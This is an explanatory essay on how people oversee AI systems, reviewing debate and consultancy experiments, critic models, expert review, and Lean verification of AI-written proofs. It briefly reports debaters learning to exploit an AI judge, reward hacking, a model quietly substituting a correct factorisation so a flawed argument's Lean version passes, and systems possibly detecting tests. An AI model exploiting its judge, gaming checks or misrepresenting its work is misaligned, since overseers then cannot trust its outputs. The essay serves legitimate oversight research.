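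Among people who judged the same statements before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Among people who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the debate group started below chance and ended less than eight points above it. Some of its improvement could have come from people giving up a false belief and guessing, which would also move accuracy towards 50%.

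The final scores of the debate and consultancy groups differ by about nine points. The reported percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which gives this difference a standard error of seven to eight points, so it could easily be due to chance. Two other groups that read debates started near 50% and ended at 58% and 63%. Neither gain was significant after correction for the number of tests, but all three debate groups improved, so debate probably helped these judges modestly.

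Voting improved accuracy further. The majority answer of small groups was right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% after it, or 45.8% and 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Filtering by confidence also helped somewhat. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgements met that threshold.

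OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the same pairs of statements before it read any debate. A developer who could trust such a model would therefore get much more accurate answers by asking it directly than by relying on human judges. Debate is meant for models that a developer can't trust, but Carro and colleagues did not test models that chose which side to argue or had practised misleading people. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist in the subjects checked them.

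Debates helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved to 90%, but Google's small Gemma model fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also describe two 2026 studies that trained models through debate. Kenton and colleagues found that this led to less reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, than ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge.

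### AI critics

A critic is a model that lists the faults in another model's answer. A person decides which faults are real and then accepts or rejects the answer. Unlike in a debate, the model that wrote the answer cannot reply. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues introduced in 2024, lists errors in computer code. According to Shi and colleagues, it improved individual people's work, but people using it did no better than the model alone.

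The clinicians who checked GPT-4's answers caught about 44% of the wrong ones and rejected 8% of the right ones. Suppose, for example, that reviewers with the same rates get a critic that objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and that its objections are independent of the reviewers' own. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time.

| How reviewers use the critic | Wrong answers rejected (of 50) | Right answers rejected (of 950) |
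|---|---|---|
| No critic | 22 | 76 |
| Accept every objection | 44 | 251 |
| Accept three in four valid objections and one in four mistaken ones | 39 | 120 |

Reviewers who accept every objection the critic raises catch twice as many errors but reject over three times as many right answers. The critic is much more useful to reviewers who can tell valid objections from mistaken ones. Telling them apart still requires a judgement about chemistry or medicine, but on a narrower question than whether the whole answer is right.

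*DeepFact* provides the best evidence that specialists can use AI assistance to catch a model's errors. Its reviewers were far more accurate when they ruled on specific objections from AI agents than when they judged claims by themselves. Unlike most participants in the experiments on conversation and debate, these reviewers were specialists in the field they judged.

### The missing specialists

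Recchia, Shi and Carro mostly recruited laypeople through online platforms. Their results are good evidence that laypeople with minutes to spend on a question can't reliably catch the errors of a model that knows more than they do. There is also fairly consistent evidence that showing them the model's verdict makes their errors more like the model's. These results don't establish how often a chemist would catch errors in chemistry with the help of a critic or a debate.

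Specialists might benefit more from assistance, because they can check the facts that a critic or debater points to. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers some support for this. In that study, 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code, on tasks with an obvious defect, a hidden one or none. People who rated their Python programming skill more highly oversaw the agents more effectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so practice at delegating to AI doesn't seem to replace knowledge of the subject.

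But experts can also be misled, as radiologists were by GPT-4's ranked lists of diagnoses. Irving and Askell also thought that knowing a subject might be quite different from being good at judging arguments about it. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", similar to the amateur "superforecasters" who predict world events better than many professionals. The two people who scored about 90% without AI in Recchia's second experiment may have had a talent for judging arguments, or they may have been lucky. They answered 48 questions each, which is not enough to show that they would do as well in other subjects.

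Testing specialists properly would be expensive because strong models make so few errors. A model that is right 95% of the time gets about ten of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions wrong. If specialists caught half of those errors, the estimated catch rate would have a standard error of 16 points. Reducing that to five points would require about 100 wrong answers, and therefore about 2,000 questions. At GPQA's pay of almost $100 an hour and its pace of 15 minutes per question, having one specialist judge each answer would cost about $50,000 for each kind of assistance tested. Writing and validating the questions would cost nearly $400,000 more.

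Researchers could save most of this money by planting errors or by telling the model to argue for wrong answers half the time. But specialists who notice that half the answers are wrong will be more suspicious than they would be with a model that is nearly always right. The clinician who learned of GPT-4's poor record on the exam questions became more suspicious in the same way. An experiment with many planted errors would therefore probably overstate the share of errors that specialists catch in ordinary use.

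## From exam questions with known answers to work beyond any expert

Every oversight experiment described so far needed someone who knew the right answer. If an AI system does work that no person can do, nobody can grade it that way. Researchers therefore use the gap between non-experts and experts as a stand-in for the gap between experts and a superhuman system. They hope that if some form of assistance lets physicists supervise a model that answers chemistry questions, it would also let chemists supervise a model whose answers rely on chemistry nobody has discovered yet.

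The physicist and the chemist have a similar problem. Each can follow some steps in the model's answer but has to take others on trust, and can't easily tell which unfamiliar claim is doubtful. GPQA's non-experts scored only 34% even with unrestricted web access, so being able to look things up didn't make up for their lack of training. Experts probably wouldn't do much better with material that is just as unfamiliar to them.

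On GPQA Diamond, the leading models now score about 26 points higher than the experts OpenAI recruited. This lead is smaller than the 31-point gap between experts and non-experts on the full set, but it is limited because scores can't exceed 100%. A model that knew ten times as much chemistry as today's models would gain a few points at most, so these scores don't measure how far a model is beyond the experts.

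### Where the analogy may fail

Specialists wrote the GPQA questions already knowing the answers. The facts are mostly in papers and textbooks, and a physicist could learn enough chemistry to follow them with a few years of study. No textbook covers a discovery that only a model has made, so in this respect the gap between human overseers and the model is worse than the gap between non-experts and experts that GPQA measures.

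A model whose work goes beyond any expert might still be able to teach experts to understand it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans", but that it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". If so, mathematicians learned little partly because the proof was badly explained, which is easier to fix than a lack of ability.

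GPQA also aimed for questions that non-experts would fail. Nobody selects an AI system's ordinary work that way, and some of it will be easy to check, as the factors of RSA-260 were. The non-experts' 34% accuracy therefore probably understates how well less knowledgeable people could supervise a typical task. It may be a more accurate guide to the tasks that matter most to oversight, since people will catch obvious errors anyway.

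GPQA's questions are short and multiple-choice, whereas a superhuman system might produce a million lines of code or a plan for reorganising a hospital, with no list of alternatives to choose from. Reviewing such work takes far longer, but the reviewer also has more to test, because code can be run.

Some of these differences make GPQA too pessimistic and others make it too optimistic, so its percentages don't predict how often experts would misjudge a superhuman system. The analogy is more useful for ruling out oversight methods. If a method doesn't let physicists supervise a chemistry model, even though chemists understand everything the model knows, it will probably also fail when nobody understands what the model knows. Success would be weaker evidence, because the method may have depended on facts that were already published.

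### Work without an answer key

Much professional work has no single right answer. Epoch AI suggests testing models on such work with the methods people already use to judge each other's work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad did this when they marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human contestants' solutions. Epoch AI proposes trying the same with conference prizes, law reviews and short-story contests.

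Judges of such work often disagree. The two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers agreed on 77% of them. For OpenAI's GDPval (2025), professionals compared work such as legal briefs and nursing plans without knowing whether a person or a model had made it. Two graders agreed about 71% of the time.

These figures limit how well any judge can score. If a share *s* of committees would accept a paper, two committees chosen at random agree about it with probability

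*s*² + (1 − *s*)².

Because committees agree with each other on 77% of papers, a judge who always knew what most committees would decide would match any single committee on only 77% to 87% of papers. The lower figure applies if committees are unanimous on 54% of papers and evenly split on the rest, and the higher one if every paper divides them 87 to 13. For the GDPval graders, the same calculation gives 71% to 82%. A model that matches one grader 80% of the time might therefore have reached the highest score the test allows.

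Two reviewers can disagree about a long paper and both be right, which isn't possible when an expert and an answer key disagree on a chemistry question. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports two reactions to the more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at cited other authors better. These reactions are compatible, since the two men may have read different papers and cared about different things.

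Combining more experts doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. On a question of quality, a large vote only shows what most of the voters prefer, and the majority might be different in another profession or country. A developer can still separate questions of quality from questions of fact. For example, a lawyer can check whether the cases cited in a legal brief exist without deciding whether the brief's strategy is the best one.

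### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can check arguments in place of people. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks each proof against its statement. As *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains, a proof that passes is guaranteed to establish the statement, and nobody needs to read the proof.

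The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude, relies completely on machine checking. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean announced "full confidence" in the proof one day after Alpöge did. A bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, could let a false proof through, and Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to contain the same bug. Human experts who learned from the same textbook are more likely to share a mistake.

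Lean's kernel can't determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove the famous conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The theorem is then trivial to prove, and Lean will accept the proof.

People guard against a formal proof of the wrong statement by reading the statement and the definitions behind it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote a long formal proof of a theorem from quantum computing theory. Automatic checks confirmed that the proof had no unproven steps and used only three standard axioms. One of the people who first proved the theorem then worked with the team to trace the statement's definitions down to Lean's most basic concepts and check that nobody had weakened the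 conclusion or added an assumption. This still relies on expert judgement, but the experts have much less to read than the full proof.

### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory shows how much can depend on the statement being proved. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to prove that a quantum version of it exists mathematically and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's model proved existence for the pure theory, which has no matter particles. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model had a written proof on 9 September and that the company held back the announcement until the Lean version was complete on 16 October.

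Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists, among them David Gross and Michael Douglas, then checked whether the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, but that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. So the experts vouched for what the model had proved and relied on the computer to check the steps.

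The mathematician Peter Woit disputes that the result solves half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes existence proofs by "compactness" unless they also establish further properties of the theory. A compactness argument shows that a series of approximations has some limit but may reveal little about it. Jaffe sat on the committee, and Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone". The disagreement is about which theorem the prize problem requires, so rechecking the proof in Lean can't resolve it.

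### When the paper and the code differ

A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a ChatGPT model a flawed argument that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but the argument wrongly factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this product equals −1, while the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the proof passed Lean's check. A user who saw only that the proof passed would have believed the original argument was sound.

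Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean version needs five, so it proves something weaker. Another estimate differs in both its content and its method. They say the Lean check is no evidence that the paper's argument is right, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

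This probably doesn't matter for the main theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who builds on a lemma from the paper has only the paper to rely on, as does anyone who wants to use the written proof to find out how the model reasons.

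Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is in general harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop, because the translator has to resolve ambiguities. This result concerns the worst case, and human readers easily resolve most ambiguities in a well-written paper. The result is therefore better evidence against fully automating the comparison than against having a person do it.

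Many AI results have no formal proof. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, and about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated a central argument and the construction that two of the papers took from it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. The commentator thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs. Oversight of such papers still depends on a specialist reading the argument. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

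OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the company did not publish the failures. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants to see them. They would help outsiders estimate how often the model claims to have a proof when it doesn't, and reviewers need that rate to know how seriously to take their own doubts about a paper.

Formalisation can also test mathematics that people wrote, as it did with the published theorems that lacked a necessary assumption. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how the company Axiom Math has since had AI agents translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages that mathematicians have been building since 2005, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Each result in such a library depends on earlier ones, so if an early definition is subtly wrong, thousands of later theorems can pass the check and still be about the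 wrong objects. The definitions therefore deserve most of the human reviewers' time.

### The audit of FrontierMath

AI systems can also search for errors that experts have missed and leave the decision to people. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath, its set of original mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Software grades a model's answer by comparing it with the recorded one, but people wrote both the problems and the recorded answers.

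Expert mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem. Epoch AI had commissioned second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI said in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that it believed most of the flags were valid and would release corrected scores after a thorough human review.

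A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Those 147 problems were 42% of the original 350. That is more than the first flags suggested, perhaps because the update also fixed smaller faults.

If 42% of the problems were already faulty when the second reviewers looked at their sample, those reviewers found only about one fault in eight. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI added the hardest problems later and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors. Even so, the expert reviewers clearly missed most of the faults. Most wrong solutions by good mathematicians look right, and a reviewer who can't spend hours or days on a problem has to rely largely on how the author's solution looks.

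The human reviewers in the second round had an easier job because the AI system had shown them where to look. The specialists in *DeepFact* also did much better when they judged specific objections. This procedure still misses any error that the models fail to detect, so the corrected set may contain undiscovered errors.

### Experiments and predictions

Epoch AI has also built a set of problems that no human has solved. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the set includes a problem only if a computer can verify a solution, so that nobody has to read each AI-written proof. People can therefore grade a model on these problems even if it is better than every expert. But the set leaves out any important problem whose solution can't be checked this way.

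Experiments let people check engineering work they don't understand. If a model rewrites a program to make it faster, people can time both versions without understanding the new one. But they still have to decide what to measure. If the new version is faster because it skips a case that the tests don't cover, the timing won't show it.

Rare failures are also hard to find by experiment. If a system has worked *n* times without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. It therefore takes about 3,000 successful trials to show that failures happen less than once in a thousand uses, and about three million to show that they happen less than once in a million. These figures assume that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful if the system can detect that it is being tested.

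Successful predictions can show that a theory works long before anyone can prove it. Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions matched measurements extremely closely, and many of them found OpenAI's existence proof of little use. An overseer could likewise test an AI system's claims by asking for predictions that experts would not have made and waiting to see whether they come true.

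Having to wait for outcomes is a serious limitation. People can soon score a forecast about next month's prices, but they can't score a forecast about how a pension reform will work out in 2060 in time to help anyone choose the reform. And if a government adopts one of two plans, it learns how that plan turned out but not how the other would have. People can check an AI adviser's record on short-term questions and hope that it carries over to long-term ones, but nobody can test that assumption in advance.

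### STOC's response to papers nobody understands

Even when a proof is correct, a scientific community may also want its authors to understand it. STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, changed its rules for 2027 because AI tools let authors solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns of talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own papers. STOC also expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for its 99-person committee to discuss, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years.

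Each author may now appear on at most five submissions. The papers are public and carry their authors' names, partly so that authors stand behind their work. STOC's call for papers requires every listed author to be human and makes the authors responsible for the submission. Reviewers may use language models to check correctness and earlier work but remain responsible for their reviews.

STOC requires each paper to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the result, the difficulties and the ideas behind the proof. Authors may use AI to prepare slides, but a person has to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Authors are not allowed to use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof.

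This tests people's understanding rather than a paper's correctness. An author can give a clear talk about a false theorem, and a correct proof can fail because its author can't explain it. A video recorded in advance also doesn't show how an author would handle an unexpected question, since a model could have written the explanation for the author to learn. But the rule means that at least one person has tried to understand each paper, and reviewers who want to check a result will need such people. STOC calls its new rules experiments, and it is too early to say whether they work.

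### What still needs human judgement

Woit distinguishes mathematics from theoretical physics in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. If a long AI-written paper comes with a Lean proof of something new and important, readers know that it contains something worthwhile. They have no such assurance about a paper that proposes a new theory of physics. A computer could confirm that the theory's equations follow from its assumptions, but testing whether those assumptions describe nature requires experiments, which in some areas nobody can perform.

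The same is true outside physics wherever people can't specify in advance what would count as success. A hospital can measure whether a new schedule shortens waiting times, but those measurements don't determine how much longer one group of patients should wait so that another can be seen sooner. A model may predict the consequences better than anyone, but its recommendation also includes a choice between the two groups, and reviewers who overlook that choice will approve it unintentionally.

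Supervising AI includes tasks of this kind. Suppose a model proposes a way to train its successor to stay honest when nobody is checking. Researchers can verify the proposal's mathematics and run the training on a small scale. But they also have to decide what counts as honesty in unclear cases, and the failures they fear most might appear only in a more capable system or after its release. They would have to judge these points by their own reading of an argument from a model that knows more than they do, much like a physicist using a search engine to answer a chemistry question.
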